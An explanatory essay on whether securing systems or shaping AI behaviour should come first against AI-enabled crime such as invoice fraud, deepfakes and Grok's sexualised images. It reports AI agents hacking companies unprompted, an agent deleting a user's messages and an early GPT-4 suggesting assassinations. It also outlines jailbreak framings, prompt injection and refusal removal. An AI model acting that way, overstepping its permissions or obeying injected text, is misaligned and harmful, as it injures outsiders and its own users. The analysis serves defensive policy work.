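# Cybersecurity or AI alignment first: the debate over how to defend against near-term AI-related crime

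## The crimes, the defences and what "priority" means

AI-related crime covers crimes that people commit using artificial intelligence (AI) systems or against them, and unauthorised acts by AI systems that nobody told to break the law. Criminals have used chatbots to write fraudulent emails, voice-cloning programs to impersonate relatives, and image generators to make sexual pictures of children. People who study the problem disagree about where to stop it. Some would start by securing the data, accounts and systems that criminals attack, because they doubt anyone can make AI systems refuse criminals reliably. Others would start with the AI systems and work on what they refuse, what they detect and what they do unprompted. The debate is about the near term, meaning the next few years and systems like today's.

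### Four kinds of crime

In *AI crime*, a short paper for a United Nations research institute, the criminologist Marie-Helen Maras (2026) sorts crimes by the part the computer plays: crimes against the machine, using the machine, in the machine and by the machine. She takes the first three from an older typology of cybercrime. Put more plainly and slightly more narrowly, the four categories are breaking into computers, deceiving people for money, making illegal content, and unauthorised acts by AI agents.

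A thief might break into a company's web server by having a model find an unpatched flaw and write a program to exploit it. Maras puts attacks on AI systems themselves, such as corrupting a model's training data, in the same category.

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) gives an example of deception. In 2025, a mother paid $15,000 after hearing a voice that sounded like her daughter's, saying she was in legal trouble and asking for help. The voice was a deepfake, a synthetic imitation of a real person.

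In crimes involving illegal content, the material itself is the offence. Maras cites Operation Cumberland, a 2025 operation involving 19 countries in which police arrested people linked to an online platform for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Adults are victims too. Rescorla describes how users of the social network X had its built-in AI system, Grok, turn ordinary photographs other people had posted into explicit ones. Whether that is a crime depends on the country.

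In January 2026, Maras called crime by autonomous AI systems an "anticipated evolution". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a Reuters report from that September, based on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and a BBC report that Meta had said its AI hacked another company. "Crime" is a loose word for such acts. Tong (2025), in *The New Actor*, observes that human intent still initiates crimes committed with AI or against it, and that humans profit from them and bear the legal consequences. If an agent breaks in without being asked to, there may be no such person, and Maras names liability as one of the problems the courts have yet to solve. In this report, "crime" covers conduct that would be criminal if a person did it.

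The kinds overlap (a faked nude picture can serve for blackmail), and nobody has a reliable worldwide count of any of them.

### Models, agents and defences

Most people use a chatbot through a provider such as OpenAI or Google, which runs the model on its own computers and can therefore see what customers ask and cut them off. Developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download a model, run it in private and train it further. Rescorla points out that users of such a model can leave out the provider's filters and undo the model's trained refusals with little loss of ability, and that no developer can recall a model after releasing it.

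A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its provider meant to block. Some are very simple. Rescorla mentions researchers who rewrote forbidden requests as verse, and others who asked for help with a novel in which a persuasive hero emails a concert-goer to get her credit card details.

An AI agent is a model connected to software tools. A surrounding program gives the model a list of the tools, the model outputs the name of the one to use, and the program runs that tool and returns the result. This repeats until the task is done. An agent with access to a calendar can book meetings, and one with access to a command line can do whatever its user could do on that computer, often without anyone approving the steps.

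There are two families of defence against these crimes. The first, cybersecurity, means protecting data, accounts, software and networks from unauthorised access or damage, whatever tool the attacker uses. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), recommends that companies worried about ransomware, malicious software that locks a computer until the owner pays, keep offline backups, require a second proof of identity at login, update software promptly and give accounts no more privileges than they need. This advice applies whether or not the intruder used AI.

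Safeguards are the measures an AI provider takes against misuse: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring and banning accounts, and limiting who gets access. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers using such measures during training, at release and in later monitoring, so that if one fails, less damage results.

### Strict and loose alignment

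The word "alignment" causes a lot of confusion in this debate. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, define it as the extent to which an AI system acts in the way its developer intended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it similarly, in terms of intended behaviour, goals and values. In this strict sense, an aligned system does what its developer and user intend, whether or not those intentions are good.

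In the loose sense, alignment means getting a model to refuse harmful requests. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) uses "safety alignment" in roughly this way, for training that should discourage harmful actions and produce refusals. Rescorla also calls refusal training "alignment" and distinguishes it from filters, which sit outside the model.

The two senses agree when the developer wants the model to refuse and the model follows the developer's wishes over the user's. Otherwise they can differ sharply. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only then to be harmless. Guest and colleagues report that when a tester of the early version posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. The early version was very good at doing what its user asked, though nobody suggests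 that OpenAI meant to release it.

Guest and colleagues call the general difficulty the "bad principal problem". If a system's principal, meaning whoever it is aligned with, wants to do harm, better alignment helps them do it. Maras gives the example of Xanthorox, reportedly a language model that its makers built for cybercrime and host on their own servers. If that description is accurate, a Xanthorox that writes malicious software on request is perfectly aligned in the strict sense. So no one can judge the claim that better alignment reduces crime without knowing which sense of "alignment" is meant and whose intentions the system is aligned with.

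Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a bad end. Misalignment is harm caused by the system acting against the intentions of its developer or user. Rescorla mentions a Meta employee whose AI agent tried to delete all her messages, which was misalignment but not really a crime. Break-ins, frauds and illegal images are mostly misuse, while the unprompted hacking by agents is misalignment.

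Some cases are hard to classify. A jailbroken model breaks its developer's rules but does what its user wants. It makes sense to call this misuse, because a person intended the harm. In prompt injection, an outsider plants text that an agent reads and then follows. This turns the agent against its own user, but a person is still behind it.

### One false invoice, from start to finish

Suppose a criminal gets into a timber merchant's mailbox and learns from the emails that a building firm owes the merchant $48,000, due on Friday. He asks a chatbot for a polite email in the merchant's style, with an invoice and a note that the bank details have changed, and sends it from the merchant's real address. A clerk at the building firm updates the details and orders the payment. The money arrives in an account the criminal controls, and he starts moving it on.

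The FBI calls this business email compromise. According to IC3's *Business Email Compromise (BEC)*, criminals frequently carry it out through a genuine business account that they have taken over. Reported losses in the United States came to about $3 billion in 2025, of which businesses tied some $30 million to AI. The fraud could fail at seven points:

| What stops it | Who acts | Which side owns it |
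|---|---|---|
| A second login check keeps the criminal out of the mailbox | The timber merchant | Cybersecurity |
| The chatbot refuses to write the email | The AI provider | AI behaviour |
| Account monitoring leads to a ban | The AI provider | AI behaviour, as a safeguard |
| An email filter blocks or flags the message | The building firm or its email service | Cybersecurity |
| The clerk phones the merchant before changing the bank details | The building firm | Neither |
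| A bank questions the payment | The sending or receiving bank | Neither |
| Police get the money frozen | Police, with the banks | Neither |

Refusal is difficult because a merchant who really has changed banks needs exactly the same email. The email is fraudulent only because the person asking for it is not the merchant, and that fact lies outside the conversation. A model might well refuse a user who says he is committing fraud, but he doesn't need to mention it.

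Account monitoring has a better chance because it can detect a pattern across requests. A customer who drafts change-of-bank letters for forty unrelated businesses is odd, even if each letter is harmless. The AI provider runs this defence, but it is not alignment in either sense because it does not change how the model behaves. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no provider can monitor him, and he can remove the model's refusals.

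An email filter that checks whether the sender's address is genuine will pass this message, because the address is genuine. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Phishing attacks* that some fraudulent messages will always get through, and advises layers of defence that combine technology, process and people.

A call-back rule belongs to the process part. The Secret Service, which investigates financial crime in the United States, advises firms to verify payment instructions by phoning a known number before they pay. The number should come from the firm's own records, since the criminal may have put his own in the email. Under the NCSC's broad view of defence, this rule could count as cybersecurity. But the call doesn't secure any data, account or network, and it would work equally well against a forged letter, so the rule fits better outside both cybersecurity and AI alignment.

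Checks by a bank can recover a fraudulent payment that no one else has caught. In March 2025 an FBI team had a bank account frozen after an elderly home buyer in Missouri received false instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to it. In April a city government office in Oregon, deceived in a similar way, sent more than $6 million to the same account. Luckily for the city, the criminals had reused an account about which the receiving bank was already on alert. That bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions, which turned out to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the money.

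The police come last. The same team asks banks to freeze stolen funds through the FBI's Financial Fraud Kill Chain. In 2025 the team took up 3,900 cases in which criminals had tried to steal a total of $1.16 billion, and it got 58% of the money frozen. For transfers within the United States, IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives a rate of 61%. Those are good results, but they cover only cases that reached the team. Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to IC3 that year across all types of crime. The FBI stresses that a victim has to contact the bank immediately.

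The table would look different for other crimes. Someone who makes sexual images of a classmate on his own computer doesn't break into any system, and there is no payment for a bank to question. If an AI agent attacks a company without being told to, the provider has no criminal customer to ban, and what the agent will do unprompted becomes much more important.

### Three meanings of "priority"

People who say that cybersecurity or alignment should have priority may be answering different questions.

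Priority can mean where the next dollar should go, which depends on what that dollar would change, not on how important a defence is overall. A firm that already has a second login check on every account gains little by paying for another. Guest and colleagues apply this reasoning to alignment research. AI companies have commercial reasons to fund work that makes their systems more useful, so a government or charity that pays for the same work may add little. It does better to fund the alignment work that most reduces accidents and misuse.

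Or the question may be who has a legal duty to act, and who is held responsible if they don't. In the invoice case, a legislature could require the AI provider to look for fraud, the merchant to protect its mailbox, or the bank to query a large payment to a new account. Legal duties and spending can favour different defences. A government might subsidise login protection for small firms and still hold AI providers responsible for monitoring their customers.

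The order of measures can matter even when everyone agrees on the full list. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found 271 vulnerabilities in the browser. Rescorla notes that Mozilla had early access to Mythos. He expects many other software makers to be less fortunate, because attackers with similar tools will find flaws in their software and use them before the repairs reach users. Letting defenders use a model before attackers can is a decision about order, and it need not cost much or require a new law.

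Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A person could consistently support spending the next public dollar on securing small firms' logins, placing the legal duty on AI providers, and asking those providers to give defenders a head start with each new model.

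## The case for securing data and systems first

The chatbot in the invoice case had no way to tell a criminal from a merchant who really had changed banks. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most misuse of AI is like this, so the main defences belong outside the model. Another argument for securing data and systems first starts from the fact that criminals can get models no company controls. A third is that a secure system keeps out attackers of every kind, perhaps including an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes. These arguments are largely independent, so if one is wrong, the others may still hold.

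### A phishing email is an ordinary email

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into giving away a password or opening something harmful. In small tests of their own, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails, tailored to one person from public information. But such an email may mention only an urgent project deadline and an attachment to open. The harmful part is in the attachment, or on a linked web page, and the criminal never has to show either to the model. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

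1. Whether a piece of text does harm often depends on how someone uses it.
2. The model usually lacks that information, and a criminal can withhold it.
3. So the model has to treat harmful and harmless requests alike, and either refuse both or fulfil both.
4. Refusing both would block too much legitimate work. (Nobody wants a chatbot that won't write emails.)
5. Therefore the main defences against misuse have to be somewhere other than the model.

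Narayanan and Kapoor think developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, but a model that nobody could jailbreak would still write the email, because writing it breaks no rule. They make the same point about disinformation, because a propagandist can have a model summarise news stories accurately and then add the misleading context himself.

Proponents of securing systems first want to defend the places where criminals use a model's output. For phishing, those are inboxes and browsers. Engineers have spent about two decades improving email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, and these tools work on a message whether a person or a model wrote it.

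*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, extends the argument from one email to a whole attack. The attacker scans social media profiles, picks targets, writes to each of them, and uses the passwords he collects to exploit their accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that none of these tasks is inherently malicious. That is hard to accept of the last one, but their main point holds for the earlier steps, which are harmful because of how they fit together. That information may exist only in the attacker's own program, which gives the model one task at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that alignment somewhat hinders casual criminals, but they think its weakness against determined ones is inherent.

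The claim most open to challenge is that a model must refuse both requests or fulfil both. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's move away from training models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. The newer training judges the safety of the answer, so a model can respond to a risky question in general terms. Someone who asks about a software flaw might get an explanation of how it works but no program to exploit it. This provides a middle option for technical questions, but not for the phishing email, which contains no dangerous detail to leave out.

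### When refusing everything is worth it

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, the clearest being sexual material depicting children. Such material is harmful however it is used, so a model's lack of context makes no difference, and they consider it important to train models to refuse to produce it. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that preventing it will require new approaches to AI safety.

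Intimate images of adults are a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed nonconsensual fake nudes as another exception, then changed their minds after a reader objected. A model can't tell whether the person in a photograph has consented, so, as with emails, it can only refuse all nudes or none. In this case, however, they think refusing all of them is a worthwhile tradeoff, and many developers do so.

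That correction weakens their general conclusion more than they acknowledge. A model that lacks context has to treat a whole category of requests alike, but this doesn't prove that the defence belongs outside the model. Whether treating them alike is tolerable depends on how much legitimate use the category contains. Email has an enormous amount, while undressing people in ordinary photographs has very little. Many requests fall somewhere between, such as imitating a particular person's voice, and the argument provides no general rule for them.

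Rescorla, whose draft otherwise supports defending downstream, takes a similar view on images. Software that detects nudity already exists, so he thinks providers of hosted models could largely prevent the models from producing explicit pictures. Allowing only some explicit pictures is much harder, because there is no generic test of consent and no reliable way to tell a subject just under 18 from one just over. He expects much less of this material would circulate if mainstream platforms enforced strict rules.

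The downstream tools are also weaker here than for email. Rescorla explains that typical detection software, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, compares a picture with a database of known illegal images. A newly generated picture has no match in the database.

In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about law and AI, objected to the 2024 essay. He argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He says that finding the best place for a measure takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements ruling out either the model or its surroundings are unhelpful.

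O'Keefe is right, but his objection applies more to the essay's title than to its text, because Narayanan and Kapoor name exceptions and deny that aligning models is useless. They still disagree about the default. Narayanan and Kapoor would look outside the model first, while O'Keefe would decide case by case. The example of the images supports O'Keefe, but Narayanan and Kapoor's default seems right for phishing, where a model has so little information on which to base a refusal.

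### What the provider can find out

Narayanan and Kapoor do want AI companies to act against criminals. They describe monitoring accounts and identifying misuse afterwards as a far easier technical problem than building safety into a model. An analyst can look at the pattern across an account's requests, and sometimes has the finished attack as evidence of intent, such as a disinformation campaign that used a model's text. The prospect of a ban or prosecution may also deter people. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) likewise states as a general principle that detection matters more than prevention.

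In 2024 there was little evidence of how well this monitoring worked, because the companies disclosed so little. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore proposed requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

Even if the context argument is sound, it doesn't show that cybersecurity should come first, because the AI provider does the monitoring. The argument supports any defence outside the model, including the provider's fraud analysts and the clerk who phones the timber merchant, as well as the login check on the merchant's mailbox.

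The phishing example is also dated, because it assumes that the criminal asks for a single email and does everything else himself. If he instead gives the whole job to an AI agent, which finds the employees, writes to them, builds a fake login page and collects the passwords, the model processes the fake page as well as the email, and the provider has a record of both. A long conversation can be nearly as revealing if the user asks first for the email, then for a way past spam filters, and then for help with somebody else's account.

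The more work a criminal delegates to an AI agent, the less he can rely on its lack of context to avoid refusal or detection. He can still hide his purpose by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces, perhaps across several accounts or providers, and a program can do some of the splitting. But he then has to coordinate the pieces himself, so the agent saves him less work.

More context won't always show whether someone is attacking a system or defending it. Scale Labs, the research arm of a company that tests AI models, notes that people who defend networks routinely study malicious software, examine exploits and scan their own systems for weaknesses. To a model, this work looks much like an attack. An agent might have a complete record of every command in a break-in and still lack the deciding fact of whether the owner agreed to it. Rescorla finds it unclear how well providers' defences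 will separate legitimate security research from attacks.

A provider could get that fact from outside the conversation. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes sorting a model's outputs into risk categories and checking whether the user has the credentials for each category. The credential might be proof of employment at a particular institution or an identity check like the ones banks run on new customers. This could work reasonably well for exploit code, which few people need. It would be much less useful for email, because so many people write emails that the provider would have to check almost everyone. A criminal who has taken over the timber merchant's mailbox may also be able to take over a verified AI account.

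Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a model with extensive access to a user's personal information could judge his intentions better. But they objected that such access would violate the principle of least privilege, the security rule that a program should have access only to what it needs, and would give thieves a new way to steal the data. This is a good objection to collecting personal information in order to judge people. It is weaker when a user has already connected an agent to his files and mailbox so that it can do its work, though a provider that examined all of this for signs of crime would create another privacy problem.

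The 2024 argument therefore still holds for single, innocent-looking outputs and for criminals who carefully divide their work, but not for agents in general.

### Models that no one can recall

All of that concerns criminals who use a model on a provider's computers. Rescorla rates the safeguards on these hosted models as "modestly effective", with providers and people who devise jailbreaks continually responding to each other. But his argument depends on open-weight models, which criminals can run on their own computers. Nobody can control or recall these models, so sophisticated criminals will have a capable AI system whatever the providers do. Rescorla concludes that society has to concentrate on limiting the resulting damage.

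A criminal doesn't need to know how to remove refusals, because other people have already published uncensored versions of popular models. Future models might be harder to modify this way, but today's are already good enough for many crimes and will remain in circulation. A model that looks safe on release may not stay safe, since the techniques for removing refusals keep improving. Rescorla thinks that, at best, well-funded attackers will have to supply their own computers and accept slightly worse results than the leading hosted models produce. He doubts that banning open models would change much, because people who wanted them for illegal purposes could easily get copies.

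Developers could try to make open models safer from the start. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* covers tamper-resistant designs and "unlearning", which aims to erase selected dangerous knowledge from a model. Critics have found that these methods either make the model less useful or can be bypassed. A more mundane obstacle is that many developers of open models have included few significant guardrails, according to the forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*.

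But Rescorla's conclusion is about sophisticated or well-funded users. Many criminals are neither, and someone who would have to rent suitable computers and set up a model may not bother. Rescorla relies on this reasoning when he recommends that mainstream platforms restrict explicit images. However, he also cites research on Mr. Deepfakes, a website for fake pornography that shut down in 2025 after press coverage and the passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law against such images. The research indicates that users moved to other sites and total activity didn't fall. This is one case, and it involves a website rather than a model's refusals, but the users seem to have found substitutes easily.

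Timing also complicates the argument. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) estimates that open models match closed ones after only a few months. AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she agrees that dangerous capabilities will spread, and she would use the delay, when people already know what criminals will soon be able to do, to build defences. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect any attempt to stop AI capabilities from spreading to be constantly eroded. They allow that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

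If a capability will reach criminals in eight months, an AI provider's restrictions can only delay their access. That delay can prevent some crime and give software makers time to find and repair flaws. Defenders depend on the provider for this head start, so the case for securing systems includes a reason to care about AI safeguards.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their 2025 essay that if developers align models so strictly that the models can't look for software bugs, defenders lose a valuable tool while determined attackers train their own. Google, for example, has built language models into its "fuzzing" software, which feeds a program unusual inputs to make it fail, and has found potential security problems more effectively than before. O'Keefe has cautioned against concluding that such tools should be available to everyone. He argued in May 2024 that wide access can increase risk even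 when a technology favours defence. This could happen if attackers adopt a new tool in a week and hospitals take a year.

The 2024 essay's estimate of how much open models add to hacking risk is probably out of date. With a larger group of researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor had compared the risks of open models with those of existing tools. They found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities but substantial risk in fake intimate images. By July 2026, researchers had used open-weight models to find and exploit vulnerabilities, in work that Rescorla cites. If open models have become good at hacking, downstream defence is more necessary. But the low estimate was also a reason to be relaxed about releasing such models, and that reason is now much weaker.

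### A repair works against any attacker

Once a firm repairs a flaw in its web server, nobody can break in through that flaw, whether a person or an AI system discovered it. The firm benefits even if AI never improves. But training a model to refuse harmful requests affects only people who try to use that model. So if nobody knows how quickly AI will improve or which models criminals will choose, securing the server looks like the safer investment.

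Narayanan and Kapoor use this reasoning when they observe that phishing defences developed against human attackers remain useful against AI. A reader commenting on their 2024 essay made it explicit with an example from public health. Better ventilation in buildings is worth having because of existing viruses, and it would also help if someone used AI to engineer a new one. RAND, an American research organisation, likewise advises that a lasting strategy depends less on how developers build models than on how and where people deploy them.

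For break-ins, this is the most convincing of the arguments, because it doesn't depend on predicting what models will refuse. But a repair closes only one hole, and AI helps attackers find others. Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time, even apart from how slowly many owners install repairs. Mozilla's more optimistic view is that software contains a finite number of defects and AI tools will eventually let developers remove them, which Rescorla thinks may turn out to be right.

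Cost may be part of the reason. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that the most powerful AI capabilities require more and more computation. A defender has to protect everything an attacker might target and may be unable to afford the best AI for all of it, while the attacker can spend the same money on one promising target.

Rescorla's most ambitious suggestion is to remove whole classes of flaw. Much of the world's software is written in C and C++, where a programming mistake can let an outsider read or overwrite parts of a computer's memory. Languages such as Rust prevent most such mistakes. Rewriting old programs in Rust used to be too expensive, but AI may make it affordable. Developers recently used Anthropic's Fable model to move Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, from the language Zig to Rust in less than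 two weeks. Fewer examples start from C or C++, and people can't carefully review so much new code, so they have to trust what the AI wrote. Rescorla leaves open whether such rewrites will make software safer. He would begin with hospitals, power, water and other critical systems, along with widely used free software that has no large company behind it.

The argument also depends partly on forecasts about AI. A firm should repair a serious flaw however AI develops, but how much it should spend looking for flaws depends on how many attacks it expects, which depends on AI.

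The argument applies to any attacker, but it leaves out some crimes. No patch would have helped the mother who heard her daughter's voice faked on the phone, or the people in fake nude pictures. For voice fraud, Rescorla proposes wider use of a system in which phone companies authenticate the calling number, better ways to confirm a caller's identity, and clearer warnings when it is unconfirmed. He doesn't expect these to solve the problem, because these frauds persuade people to act quickly and outside normal channels.

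Finally, a defence can be worth having and still burden the people who need it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that downstream defences place a great burden on the rest of society. Because anyone can now generate a realistic video, everybody has to be more careful about what they believe.

### Locks against a misaligned system

The last argument extends this reasoning from criminals to AI systems that misbehave on their own. A misaligned agent that tries to get into a bank's computers meets the same defences as a human thief. If those defences hold, the bank is safe even if nobody knows how to align the agent. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defence against misalignment, as against misuse, lies downstream of the model. Some people who worry more about AI than they do also support the idea. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 forum essay by a former risk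 modeller at Britain's AI Security Institute, treats safety as a property of whole systems and applies this view to the danger that people lose control of AI.

For agents, Rescorla suggests that an engineer assume the model is as malicious as possible and then ask how much damage it could do with its tools. If an agent can read a calendar but has no way to send anything out, it can't leak the calendar. The method works whether the agent misbehaves because of a badly worded instruction, a prompt injection or a fault in training, and the engineer doesn't need to know which. The drawback is that every restriction on an agent's tools also makes it less useful.

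Keeping intruders out doesn't protect a system from an agent that is allowed to use it. The agent that tried to delete a Meta employee's messages didn't have to break into her mailbox, because she had given it access. Only tighter permissions or a better-behaved agent would have helped.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes the claim that controlling AI systems is enough without aligning them. The group expects far more capable systems than Narayanan and Kapoor do, so much of the disagreement is about a more distant future. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also has a near-term weakness. They thought that a system that took its instructions too literally, or stole to complete an errand, would fail early tests and be redesigned before anyone trusted it with important work. They were discussing catastrophes, and nothing on that scale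 has happened. Still, press reports in 2026 that systems from Google and Meta had hacked other companies make it harder to rely on tests to catch such behaviour before it affects outsiders.

Those break-ins support both sides. Better security at the hacked companies might have stopped them, which favors securing systems first. But an agent looking for a way in needs only one badly defended company, so defenders have to secure every company, while the agent's developer has only one system to correct.

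## The case for putting the behaviour of AI systems first

People who would start with the behaviour of AI systems point out that when an AI provider changes what its chatbot will do, the change affects everyone the chatbot's users might harm, whereas a company that repairs its own server protects itself. They can add that some crimes involve no break-in, that AI systems carry out dishonest orders many human helpers refuse, and that developers could build AI agents to obey the law even when a user wants to break it. The main objection is that methods for controlling AI systems also work for people who want to use those systems to do harm.

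### One change, millions of users

Suppose criminals use one popular chatbot to send false invoices to a million small firms. A call-back rule would stop nine in ten of these frauds, but each firm has to adopt it separately, and many have never heard of the problem. The provider's best countermeasure stops only one fraud in five, but it protects all million firms at once, including those that do nothing. About 22% of the firms would have to adopt the call-back rule for it to prevent as much fraud.

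The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the argument depends on the one fraud in five never happening. If the criminal gets his invoice from another model, the provider hasn't prevented the fraud.

A provider's interventions reach millions of users, as Ball and Hackemann (2026) point out in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, which compares three kinds. Filtering the training data changes what a model knows, but it requires enormous computing power because the provider has to train the model again. Further training on people's preferences, or on a written set of principles, costs less and has fairly lasting effects. Hidden instructions and filters that operate while the model is running are easy to change, but their effect is superficial. They may still be more useful against a new type of fraud if the provider can change them in days and a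 more fundamental change would take a year.

There is also some evidence that ordinary criminals use the products these providers control. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. Members who used generative AI mostly chose mainstream products, and few used tools built for crime. The researchers also found encouraging signs that providers' guardrails were limiting new kinds of harm. The study excluded governments and serious organised crime, so it offers little evidence about the sophisticated attackers who worry Rescorla most.

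The case for putting the behaviour of AI systems first is stronger for criminals who use whatever is convenient than for those willing to run an open-weight model themselves. It also assumes that the provider wants to help. A careless change to a product could harm many people if the company has enough reach to protect millions by changing it.

### Pictures that need no break-in

The victim of a fake nude can't protect herself by securing a computer system. Her only precaution would be to keep photos of her face off the internet, which she can't fully control because friends and employers post them too. Protection therefore has to come from the tool that makes the picture, the sites where it circulates, and the law.

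The clearest example is the scandal over Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI owns along with X. A report reposted in Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the start to 29 December 2025, when X offered its users a feature for altering real photographs. According to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), users could get sexualized images with a request as simple as "remove her clothes". Grok posted the results publicly from its own X account.

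On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest surged. A New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it made in the nine days before Musk's posts. At the peak, people used Grok thousands of times an hour to undress others without their consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). The victims included celebrities and ordinary X users.

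Two groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexual. The Times ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to detect women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Times concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images and counted sexualised images of men and children as well as women. It classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* puts the estimated total at 3,002,712 out of 4.6 million.

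CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, including a schoolgirl's selfie that Grok had altered to show her in a bikini. From these it estimated that there were more than 23,000 overall. Sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, but even the lower figure is dreadful.

The totals show how widely people used the feature, but neither is a count of crimes. CCDH included images of people in underwear or swimwear, and a picture of an adult in a bikini is legal in many places even if she never agreed to it. Conger and colleagues cite research that the Mr. Deepfakes website hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak, whereas Grok produced its images within days. The comparison is rough because videos take more effort than still pictures.

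Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States quickly opened investigations into whether the images broke their laws. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026) quotes a news report that Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on the tool, and that Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation disgusting. Bloomberg Law noted on 19 January that Grok was still operating in the United States with limited government intervention.

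On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation on the network to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. The following week it announced that nobody could ask Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. They also didn't undo the earlier harm. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports CCDH's finding that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

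This was not an experiment. Musk's post drove up demand, the craze might have faded anyway, and some users may have moved to the app, where outsiders couldn't count their pictures. X also had a larger problem than Grok. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh quotes a question posted on X about whether readers have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes.

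Even so, the episode suggests that not everyone who wants such images will go looking for a way to make them. Tools for undressing people in photographs already existed, but Grok's output still rose fourteenfold once the feature was free, easy to use and prominent. Hughes and colleagues use Grok to distinguish harm that requires skilled adaptation of an AI tool from harm that a public product enables "out of the box". A provider may be unable to stop a determined specialist, but it can decline to give the same ability to every casual user of a social network, and for images that decision seems to matter a great deal. Rescorla's evidence that users of Mr. Deepfakes moved elsewhere concerns people who had already sought out a specialist site, which many Grok users had not done.

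However, the case doesn't show that more alignment research would have helped. Hughes and colleagues describe the image generator as explicitly promoted for making sexual content with very few restrictions. If so, Grok was doing roughly what its developer had built it to do, and was well aligned in the strict sense. The remedy was a different product decision, and X made part of it within days of the outcry.

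### Accomplices that do as they are told

When a crime takes several people, each of them can refuse to take part. A bookkeeper may decline to falsify the accounts, or may report the boss who asked. If the boss can give the work to an AI system instead, that check disappears unless the system also refuses.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes 13 experiments that tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them, and whether machines follow dishonest instructions more readily than people do.

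Most of the experiments used a simple task from research on honesty. A participant rolls a die in private and reports the result, earning one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on up to six. Anyone can earn more by lying, and the researchers detect cheating by comparing groups or instructions. In the first study, 597 people each had ten rolls to report. Some reported the numbers themselves, and the others passed the job to a machine in one of three ways:

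| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the numbers themselves | about 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 2, report 2" | about 75% |
| They chose a set of examples for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| They turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The less precisely people had to describe the lie, the more of them cheated. It is harder to pretend to be honest after writing "if 2, report 6" than after turning a dial towards profit, when people can tell themselves that the machine chose how to get there. In a second study, 801 people could decide whether to use the machine. About half used it, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

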